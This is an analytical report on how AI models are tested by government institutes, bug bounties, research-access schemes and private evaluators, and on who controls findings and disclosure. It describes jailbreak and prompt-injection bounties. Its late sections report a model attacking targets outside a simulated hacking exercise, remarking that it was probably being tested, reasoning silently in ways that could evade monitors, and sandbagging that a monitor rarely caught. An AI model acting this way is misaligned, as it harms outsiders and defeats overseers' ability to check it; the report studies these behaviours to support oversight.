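|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |
| Of the 211, findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 |
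| Policy cases that involved binding action | 1 |

The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant. They counted a company as having responded to a finding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed that measure to the finding. By that standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 per cent.

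Companies may have acted on some of the other 86 per cent of findings, since a developer may repair a fault without announcing it, or announce the repair without crediting the tester. If companies had quietly fixed half of these 154, the true share without a response would be 43 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and the secrecy makes it harder for customers to find out whether a published fault still exists.

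The sample also leaves out much of the work in which governments have the most influence. It contains only published reports, but AISI gave OpenAI its vulnerability reports privately, and CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. The sample also excludes findings that AISI published without naming the model, because the study required an identifiable model or developer. Companies may respond better to private findings from a partner than to a critical paper by an academic they do not know. The study is therefore stronger evidence about public accountability than about whether government testing leads to repairs.

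Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That seems plausible, but regulators in those industries can generally compel companies to cooperate, while AISI and CAISI depend on consent.

### Whether penalties drive testers out

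A developer that can refuse a test has a reason to do so if a bad result could block a launch. The reason is weaker if refusing would not avoid the penalty. Anthropic could not have avoided the June directive by refusing CAISI's tests, because Amazon found the weakness in a product already on sale. The risk of a recall after launch can even encourage a developer to allow government testing early.

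Suppose a model has a fault with a 30 per cent chance of being discovered after release, and discovery would lead to an 18-day suspension. The developer's expected loss is 5.4 days. If a government test would certainly find the fault and delay the launch by four days for repairs, the developer does better to accept the test. If officials would instead hold the model for 30 days, it does better to refuse. These numbers are invented and ignore the harm to the public, but the example shows why a government that relies on consent should treat a fault disclosed in testing more leniently than one found in use.

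Access to American developers' models mostly widened after June. Anthropic promised US agencies more access, and OpenAI sent staff to help CAISI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for four independent assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that this fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Neither company withdrew from testing because of the harshest American intervention so far.

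However, these companies had other reasons to cooperate with Washington. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could have complicated the sale. Britain has much less power over American companies. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 is also poor evidence that penalties drive developers away, since AISI had not penalised Anthropic.

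A company that expects a recall may still hand over its model but tell testers less about it. In 2025 both companies told testers things an outsider would have struggled to discover, including how their safeguards worked. Penalties could also distort the tests. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, said developers might "game" the benchmarks on which regulation depends. And if one company's report can take another's product off the market, competitors have a motive to exaggerate minor faults.

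Another drawback of export controls is that they affect foreign customers. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said those customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

Critics argue that companies have little reason to act on findings without consequences. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent is a clear counterexample, but it took only one day and protected OpenAI's own customers. Companies have less incentive when a repair would delay a launch or make a product more annoying to use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could confirm that its jailbreak had stopped working, and the published terms did not require the company to wait.

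A duty to reply would burden companies much less than a recall. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators working inside companies, suggests that a developer could publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each and the deadline. The evaluators could publish any unresolved disagreement alongside their findings. A company could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to do so openly, and researchers would no longer have to guess whether a company that said nothing had fixed the problem.

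When a fault is serious, the repair also needs checking. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company sends the verifier and an oversight body a record of what it did and why. The verifier then retests in proportion to the problem and checks whether the repair has caused related faults elsewhere. Such a check would have been useful for Fable's new filter, which blocked the reported technique but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

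Some dangers may be too urgent to wait for an exchange of documents. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, and wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review to accompany it. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately. The suspension would end automatically after a few days unless officials gave the developer a written finding that it could test and challenge in court.

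## What bug bounties and researcher access programs allow

Companies, academics and members of the public also test closed models. Anyone with an account can look for flaws, and developers offer standing rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of some of them. Academics can apply for free use of a model. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by arrangement with the developer, sometimes before release. Most of these testers have less bargaining power than a government, so their terms show what developers offer when they can set the conditions themselves. Many of these terms are public, unlike the contracts behind AISI's and CAISI's tests.

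| Decision | Public bug bounty | Research credits | Private evaluator | Government agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Almost anyone who follows the rules | Applicants the developer picks | Evaluators the developer accepts | Institutes the developer accepts |
| Version | Released products | Released models | Often unreleased | Often unreleased |
| Depth of access | Ordinary account, filters on | Ordinary programming interface | Sometimes raw reasoning or fewer safeguards | Often fewer safeguards |
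| Tasks | The developer lists which faults count | The researcher's, within the usage policy | The evaluator's | The government's |
| Publication | Timed with the developer | Usually up to the researcher | Set by contract | Set by an unpublished contract |
| Response to a finding | The developer judges, pays and repairs | None promised | The developer decides | The developer decides |

### Why most public bounties exclude jailbreaks

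Bug bounties come from software security. A researcher finds a flaw, proves it is real and reports it, and the company fixes it and pays the researcher. This works well for a fault with a definite cause, such as a bug that shows one customer another customer's chats. A jailbreak is harder to fix because a slightly different wording may still work after the developer blocks the first. *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, published on besthub.dev, reports that OpenAI left model safety out of its first bounty in 2023 for this reason.

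Google also excludes jailbreaks from the AI bounty it announced in October 2025, along with prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and alignment problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content and wants users to report them through its products, with details of the model and the context. Google does pay for attacks that have a concrete effect, such as changing a victim's account or stealing model parameters.

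The table shows the main terms of entry in 2025 and 2026.

| Programme | Who may enter | What counts | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Independent researchers | Flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, the programming interface and other software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Independent researchers | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways round account bans | $7,500 |
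| OpenAI bio bounty | Vetted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 |
| Anthropic bounty | Anyone not under US sanctions | Flaws in infrastructure and code | The rules mention only $100 awards, for minor cases |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Security researchers | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None announced |
| Google AI bounty | Independent researchers | Account tampering, data leaks, theft of model parameters | $20,000 |

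OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, to a maximum of $172,000 with bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top security award is about 23 times as large, so researchers who choose their work by the money will look for software flaws rather than safety problems.

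OpenAI (2026) opened the safety bounty in March for dangers that are not security flaws in the usual sense. It covers hidden text that makes an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers prompts that expose proprietary information about the model's reasoning, which protects the company's trade secrets more than it protects the public.

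The 50 per cent rule excludes flukes, but also attacks that would be dangerous on a large scale. If hidden text on a web page hijacked one agent in ten, and 1,000 agents visited the page, the attacker would control about 100 of them. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case under the later bounty rules. AISI's universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5 would not have qualified, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme.

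### Who judges a report, and when the researcher may publish

| Programme | Confidentiality | Who judges validity | Publishing an unfixed or rejected finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security and safety bounties | No details while a repair is under way | OpenAI | Unfixed: the researcher should wait, with no final date. Rejected: no explicit rule |
| OpenAI bio bounty | A nondisclosure agreement covers everything | OpenAI | Only if OpenAI releases the researcher from the agreement |
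| Anthropic bounty | Not even the flaw's existence, until Anthropic confirms in writing | Anthropic | Unfixed: only after that confirmation, with no final date. Rejected: unclear |

Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026 let the company decide, at its "sole discretion", whether a vulnerability exists. The company also decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. Researchers must register with an email address from HackerOne, the company that runs the programme, and add their HackerOne name to every request they send. These requirements help Anthropic tell researchers from criminals, but also let it follow a test as it happens. AISI has asked for guarantees against that kind of logging.

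Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the written confirmation that researchers need before publishing. HackerOne's general guidelines, which Anthropic asks researchers to follow, have long allowed publication as a last resort if 180 days pass without the company offering a timetable. Anthropic's rules do not specify whether this exception overrides the requirement for written confirmation.

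The rules are less clear about reports that Anthropic rejects. The duty of silence applies to a "discovered vulnerability", so a researcher could argue that it ends once Anthropic decides there is no vulnerability. But a researcher who discloses a rejected report on that basis risks losing the promised legal protection, because Anthropic decides who has followed the rules.

OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential while the company repairs it and offers to agree on a publication date afterwards. It generally does not add flaws on its own servers to the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. If OpenAI repairs such a flaw in ChatGPT without announcing it, the only public record may be whatever the researcher publishes.

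In 2025, *OpenAI – vulnerability responsible disclosure*, a post by a researcher using the name requilence, described a flaw that exposed other users' chat responses. The researcher had reported the flaw to OpenAI and received only an automatic reply. The researcher had avoided the bounty because of what the post called permanent nondisclosure agreements, and so felt free to warn the public after 45 days. If the post described those agreements accurately, the policy OpenAI published that November is milder.

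The other researcher did use the bounty. The researcher's draft on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, *URGENT*, describes a $2,000 award for a report that OpenAI had placed in the highest priority class. OpenAI was still analysing the repair and had authorised the researcher to say only that they had submitted a report and received an award. Both accounts are one-sided, and neither shows how OpenAI treats most reports. They do illustrate how a researcher who takes the money gives up control over when the public hears of the flaw.

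A government tester may accept similar delays, but it can still use a finding in the meantime. AISI can warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre while a report is confidential, whereas a bounty hunter who follows Anthropic's rules can tell only Anthropic.

### Paid attacks on biology and hacking safeguards

Developers pay for some jailbreaks but keep these programmes small and mostly private. In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. Participants were vetted biology specialists or applicants whom OpenAI approved.

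OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 prize in April 2026 for a prompt that could get the model to answer five questions. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, doubled the prize to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Even if outsiders knew the results of these contests, they could not use them to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had improved from one model to the next, because the questions, the products and the prize have all changed.

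Outsiders generally don't know the results, because the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI could keep the jailbreaks secret and still publish how many people took part and how many hours they spent, much as AISI disclosed that it spent six hours on GPT-5.5.

An unclaimed prize means little unless the number of participants is known. Suppose each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. With five participants, the prize would go unclaimed about 90 per cent of the time. With 100, it would go unclaimed only about 13 per cent of the time, so a failure by all 100 would be fairly good evidence that the chance is lower than 2 per cent. A bounty also pays only for success, so participants have no reason to document a careful search that finds nothing, whereas government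 testers routinely record their failures.

Anthropic's bounties have come closer to pre-deployment testing. In 2024 Anthropic gave participants access to an undeployed safeguard system and offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for another unreleased system. Participants could find faults before customers had the product, which is not possible in a public bounty. But Anthropic chose the participants and the subject, and paid only for verified jailbreaks.

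After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking, and published a draft of its scale for grading them. Each jailbreak gets points on four criteria, and the total determines which of five levels it falls into, from informational to critical. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools goes to the lowest level without further grading. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

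A public scale protects researchers more than "sole discretion" does, because they can work out the grade themselves and dispute the company's. Under the draft, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker could find it, while one that is already public gets the maximum. This is sensible as a measure of danger, but it means that publishing a jailbreak raises its official severity, which a developer can use to argue for keeping it confidential longer.

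The grade also depends on the date of assessment. Anthropic uses the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would receive the lowest grade. A developer that takes months to grade a report could therefore give it a lower grade than it would have received when submitted, unless the scale specifies which date to use for the comparison.

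### Research credits and ordinary accounts

Many academics want to measure how a model behaves across thousands of questions and publish the results, whether or not they find a fault, rather than earn a bounty. Their main obstacles are the cost and the developer's usage policy.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000 for research on responsible deployment, risk reduction and effects on society. The credits last 12 months and work only with publicly available models. OpenAI especially encourages applications from early-stage researchers and people with little money in countries where it sells access. Anthropic has a similar program for research on AI safety and alignment. Neither program is meant to give academics the reduced-safeguard versions that governments receive.

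A $1,000 credit buys many short questions but few long agent tasks. AISI paid roughly $85 per run of its simulated company network with two closed models, and at that price the credit would cover 11 runs. If a model failed all 11, its true success rate could still be as high as 24 per cent.

OpenAI has a far larger offer for academics who use its models as a tool. In July 2026 it announced free access through 2027 for 100,000 researchers, each of whom can invite four colleagues. The access includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the programme is aimed at scientific and mathematical work. Some recipients may study the model itself, but the offer does not change what they are allowed to try.

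Those rules matter most to anyone who tests safeguards without an invitation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing the company's safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy has also prohibited jailbreaking without its authorisation. Yet in its bounty rules, Anthropic gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. A researcher who reports one may have to admit to breaking the usage policy, and has to trust the company not to close their account.

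Researchers who test a company's model risk losing their accounts. In the best-known case, which involved images rather than dangerous information, Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen around the start of 2024 after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. A ban can end a long experiment partway through, even if the company never considers legal action.

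### What has changed since 2024

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, mapped the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers that spring and updated the policy analysis in August. They found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. Few companies gave banned users an adequate way to appeal, and researchers often could not tell which version of a model or filter they were using.

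Developers now accept reports of more kinds of fault. In 2024 OpenAI had no public bounty for hijacked agents, and Anthropic's programme for model safety was open by invitation only. Researchers can also learn more about some filters. In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking requests that Fable 5's filters are meant to block, from ransomware to exploit development. A researcher can compare a refusal with the list and judge whether the filter worked as intended. The list includes penetration testing and bug bounty work, so the filters are also meant to block some requests from professional security researchers.

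Access to stable versions has improved less. Developers commonly sell dated versions of their models through the programming interface, which helps another team repeat an experiment until the developer withdraws that version. But the filters on a dated version can still change, and Anthropic warned that Fable's might. Academics have no equivalent of the rights to notice and retesting that a government could try to negotiate.

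Harrington and Vermeulen recommended fast-track appeals for researchers and an access programme run by an independent mediator. The mediator would choose applicants on scientific merit, so a developer could not reject applicants simply for being critics. No large developer of closed models has let a mediator select its researchers. Bug bounties are mostly open, so they don't need a mediator to choose participants, but developers still judge every report themselves.

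European law offers researchers a partial way around companies' control over access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen thought it could cover AI models built into such platforms, and described a request that two campaign groups had sent Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant. Such data could show how people use a model, but it would not allow researchers to test the model before release or with its safeguards off.

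### METR and Apollo Research

Private evaluators get deeper access than academics and, unlike most bounty hunters, choose their own tasks. But they depend on developers for that access, and unlike a government, they have no minister to challenge a company's refusal and no power to close a market to it. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because an evaluator that loses access can publish little about unreleased models.

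METR has been unusually open about its terms. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, it disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information, and that no other report on its website had the same requirement. The review may not have changed anything of substance, but approval by a communications department goes beyond a check for trade secrets, and readers can take it into account only because METR disclosed it.

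In return, OpenAI had given METR access to the model's reasoning and answers to questions about its training. The case suggests a trade-off that governments also face, in which a tester who learns more about a model may have to give the company more control over the report. A contract could ease this trade-off by limiting the company's review to confidential material. Staff can check whether a paragraph reveals how the company trained its model without approving the report's conclusion.

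An evaluator that has too little time can decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own), had less than two weeks with early versions of the model before its launch in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much.

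This was better than a reassuring paragraph based on weak evidence. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's reasons, since it could have left out the test. But it launched the model without the assessment, and nothing in the published account suggests that Apollo could have asked it to wait.

Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators had gained more access to reasoning text and longer tests, though access was still inconsistent. The paper points to AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. If all evaluators insisted on the same minimum, a developer would find it harder to replace a demanding evaluator with a more accommodating one, though it could still decline to use any evaluator.

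### What the EU's code asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses that choice. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, signatories are to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, in addition to running their own tests.

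The code lets a developer skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

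Both exceptions leave room for the developer's judgement, because it makes the initial assessment of whether its new model resembles an older one and decides which applicants are qualified. Few organisations can test advanced models for biological or hacking risks, so a company could sometimes search in good faith and find nobody. It could also deliberately avoid finding anyone by advertising conditions that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office would have to examine how the company searched to tell these cases apart.

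The code also asks signatories to give evaluators adequate time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most methods. AISI and Apollo had only a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic had only recently signed the code, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's duties, so the short testing period is weak evidence of a breach.

After release, signatories are to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' questions or the answers without permission. This is a stronger guarantee than academics get from a research credit, and it addresses one of AISI's worries about tests on a developer's servers. The developer still decides who meets the published criteria.

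### Proposals for a safe harbor

A promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers would help people who have no contract with the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked for two such protections. A legal safe harbor would shield researchers from lawsuits if they followed the accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance or by giving banned researchers an independent appeal.

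Anthropic currently promises not to take legal action over research it considers to be in good faith, but the promise does not mention account bans. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, had the same gap. That policy also excluded adversarial testing of models, so the researchers doing that testing, who were the most likely to break the usage policy, had the weakest claim to protection.

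Researchers have not gained wider access through US copyright law. They asked for an exemption from its ban on circumventing technical protections so that they could test AI models for bias and similar faults. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, largely because the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban.

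*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, went further. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a central body that would pass each report to every company concerned. One jailbreak often works on several developers' models, and at present the person who finds it is responsible for telling them all. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, told researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. The central body could also set one publication date for all the companies, so that the slowest would not decide when the public learns of the flaw.

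Developers have a serious objection to promising not to ban researchers' accounts. Someone caught asking a model for help with a pathogen could claim to be a researcher, and the company might hesitate to act while the person continued. Registering researchers in advance answers much of this objection, because a criminal would have to persuade a university to vouch for them. It helps less with independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them. If one of their accounts looked suspicious, a developer could suspend it immediately but promise that an outside reviewer would decide the case within a few days.

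A programme that accepted every unwanted answer from a model used by hundreds of millions of people could also receive more reports than any team could read. Anthropic already reserves the right to close unproven reports written by AI. A standard form would help companies sort reports, and they could protect people who report minor faults without promising to pay them.

Adoption of safe harbors for AI research has been uneven since 2024. HackerOne introduced a standard version in early 2026, which its customers can choose to adopt. Anthropic (2026) closed its disclosure programme in May, and HackerOne's record of that programme lists the general safe harbor as in force but leaves the entry for the AI version empty. The empty entry may only mean that nobody filled it in, but the general safe harbor was written with software flaws in mind, so a researcher could not safely assume that it covers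 jailbreaks.

The EU's code offers the strongest protection so far. Signatories promise no legal or technical retaliation against the independent evaluators they admit after release, for testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators lose the protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use a finding as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the finding, except in unusual cases such as a serious increase in risk.

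This gives an admitted evaluator a date after which the developer can ordinarily no longer prevent publication. The public bounty rules and the published terms of British and American government testing include no such right. A student who finds the same fault with an ordinary account is not covered and, under Anthropic's bounty rules, would still have to wait for written confirmation.

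## How to judge from a report who controlled the test

The contract behind a government test is usually secret, so outsiders have to work out from the published report who made the main decisions. They can do this without access to the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a Norwegian research centre compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre was judging how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not how safe the models were. A reader can judge who controlled a test in a similar way, by asking one question about each of the seven decisions in the protocol.

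### Seven questions

| Decision | Question | A good answer | What a reader can conclude if the report is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to test | What let the testers in, and could the developer have refused? | The agreement or law, and any request the developer turned down | For a closed model in Britain or the US, the developer consented on unknown terms |
| Version and timing | Which weights and safeguards did they test, and for how long? | An identifier, the safeguard settings and the dates | The finding applies to the tested copy and perhaps not to the released one |
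| Depth of access | What could they see and change? | A list of the access they got and the access they lacked | A low score may reflect filters or shallow access |
| Tasks and effort | Who wrote the tasks, and who set the limits on attempts and computing? | The counts, the caps and the reason for each cap | A failure sets no upper limit on what the model can do |
| Environment | Who ran the machines, and with which tools? | The operator, the tools and the state of the internet connection | The model may have lacked a tool rather than a skill |
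| Publication | Who wrote the text, and who could change it? | Named authors and a statement of everyone's review rights | Someone may have removed findings |
| Consequences | What did the developer do about the result? | A specific change, its date and a retest | The fault may or may not still exist |

An omission from a report rarely shows who made a decision. Testers may leave out the number of attempts because the developer capped it, they ran out of time, or they thought readers wouldn't care. The last column lists only conclusions that hold in all of these cases.

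An omission is more informative when the same document gives the missing detail for another tester. If a developer reports how many days a private evaluator had but not how many a government institute had, that number is probably not a trade secret, and readers can reasonably ask for it.

### What a clean result can mean

If a report contains no sign that a model can help with a certain attack, the testers may have used a test that could detect the danger and found none, or they may have used one that would have missed it. The report may also leave out the information a reader needs to tell which happened.

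A reader can list what a test would need to reveal a particular danger, then check the report for each item. For hacking, the list might include a version of the model with reduced safeguards, suitable tools, enough computing power for the longest task, enough attempts to catch a rare success, and some check for sandbagging. If the report confirms every item, "the tester found no danger" is a fair summary. If it shows that an essential item was missing, the tester could not have found the danger, or could have found it only by luck. If it doesn't mention an item, the reader can't tell whether the test included it.

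An invented example shows how much it matters when a report leaves out the test method. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If it would catch one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 18 per cent. A reader who thinks the two tests are equally likely, and isn't told which one the institute ran, ends up at about 11 per cent, which is only about half the reduction that the better test would have justified.

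### The joint report on o1

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. UK AISI and US AISI, CAISI's predecessor, tested it before the release and published a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report's scores are now of historical interest, but it discloses an unusual amount about how the institutes ran the test.

The version of o1 that the testers received "did not have the full set of mitigations" planned for the public model. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers ran trial tasks, adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, fixed more bugs and ran everything again. They had to fit this work into what they called a "limited period of access", but they did not say how many days that was. They gave exact, dated versions for the comparison models but identified o1 only by its public release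 date.

The report has examples of all three kinds of result. On AISI's hacking tasks, o1 was about as good as models already on sale. It solved 79 per cent of the tasks rated suitable for technical people without security training, while the best comparison model solved 90 per cent. AISI looked for an increase in hacking ability at that level and found none.

Only two of AISI's 47 tasks were at the expert level, so the tests could show little about o1's abilities there. No task matched the skills of a state-backed team, and none of the automated tests covered social engineering (tricking people into giving access). AISI wrote that it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1".

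The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges at least once, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. It was still solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had largely levelled off, so a higher cap might well have raised its score. The cap was part of the institute's own method, so a test can understate a model's ability even when the developer didn't set the limit.

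The report includes only the American results on biology, noting that AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". AISI may have feared helping someone build a weapon, or a contract may have restricted what it could publish. Readers can't tell from this statement whether the result was worrying or reassuring, or whether the test was finished.

The report's summary gives o1's score on tasks for apprentice hackers as 46 per cent, level with the best comparison model, but its results chapter gives 36 per cent. Readers can partly check which is right, because there were 13 such tasks. Six out of 13 is 46 per cent, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36 per cent. The higher figure therefore looks more likely, unless AISI gave some tasks more weight than others.

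### AISI's findings in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes AISI's tests in two passages. The first covers the simulated attacks on software suppliers. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

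AISI found a danger here, but it could not establish how often Astra would do this to real targets. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the setting might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. The passage doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader cannot calculate how common sabotage could be without showing up in the test.

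The second passage is about whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. AISI measured two skills that could help a model evade such a monitor. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent. These results give a reason for concern, but AISI did not test directly whether Astra evades monitors, and it "was not able to complete agentic evaluations" of this.

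OpenAI's own tests in the card are a reason for caution about any low score from Astra. OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that saw only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of these deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Access to raw reasoning is therefore a weaker check for sandbagging than it was with the previous model. Astra was following instructions in this test, so the result is not evidence that it held back when AISI tested it.

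The card describes a private evaluator's access more precisely than AISI's. Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative version" for three days, with visible reasoning on two of them. For AISI, the card mentions only "a limited amount of testing time" and doesn't say which version AISI tested. OpenAI evidently doesn't always treat such details as secret, though AISI may have asked it to omit them.

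| Decision | Joint report on o1 | AISI passages in the Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to test | Unstated in the introduction and general methods | Unstated |
| Version and timing | Early version with some safeguards missing; number of days unstated | Version and number of days unstated |
| Depth of access | Tool use and control over randomness; fine-tuning not mentioned in the general methods | Raw reasoning; safeguard settings unstated |
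| Tasks and effort | Public and private tasks; attempts and message caps given for the American hacking tests | AISI's own new test, with run counts; no count for the sabotage test |
| Environment | Virtual machines set up by the institutes, with listed tools | For the hacking test, a simulation run by other AI models, with no real network |
| Publication | Written by the institutes, which shared initial findings with OpenAI before release; British biology results withheld | Published by OpenAI; who drafted or could edit the passages is unstated |
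| Consequences | The institutes say it is not a verdict on release | AISI's follow-up continues; no change by OpenAI is linked to the findings |

The o1 report supports a minimum estimate of what an early version could do on particular tasks, but not a claim that the released model was safe or no more capable than the tested version. The Astra passages show that the model sometimes attacks outsiders in a simulation and that clearer instructions made this about 30 times rarer, but they don't show how often it would happen in real use.

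Neither document fully shows who controlled the findings. In the Astra card, OpenAI printed unflattering results and AISI's own list of limitations, which suggests that AISI had some say over the text. OpenAI also introduced wider monitoring for misbehaviour alongside the model, but it attributes this to its experience of using Astra internally. By the Belfer study's standard, the monitoring would not count as a response to AISI.

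### Common misreadings

A government institute can be named in a launch document without having approved the release. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat their o1 results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". Even an independent tester may have had no say over the release. OpenAI describes outside laboratories using their own methods on early versions of GPT-5, which is good evidence of who chose the tasks but doesn't show whether any of those laboratories could have delayed the launch.

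Readers also mistake a developer's summary for the tester's own report. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the British and American tests but adds that they are "not included in this report". Someone who read only the card would learn that the governments had tested o1, but not what they found. The institutes' own report supplied much of the missing information. For Astra, AISI's December report on the Zero Energy range is the institute's own, but it covers a different test and so cannot confirm OpenAI's summary of the earlier ones.

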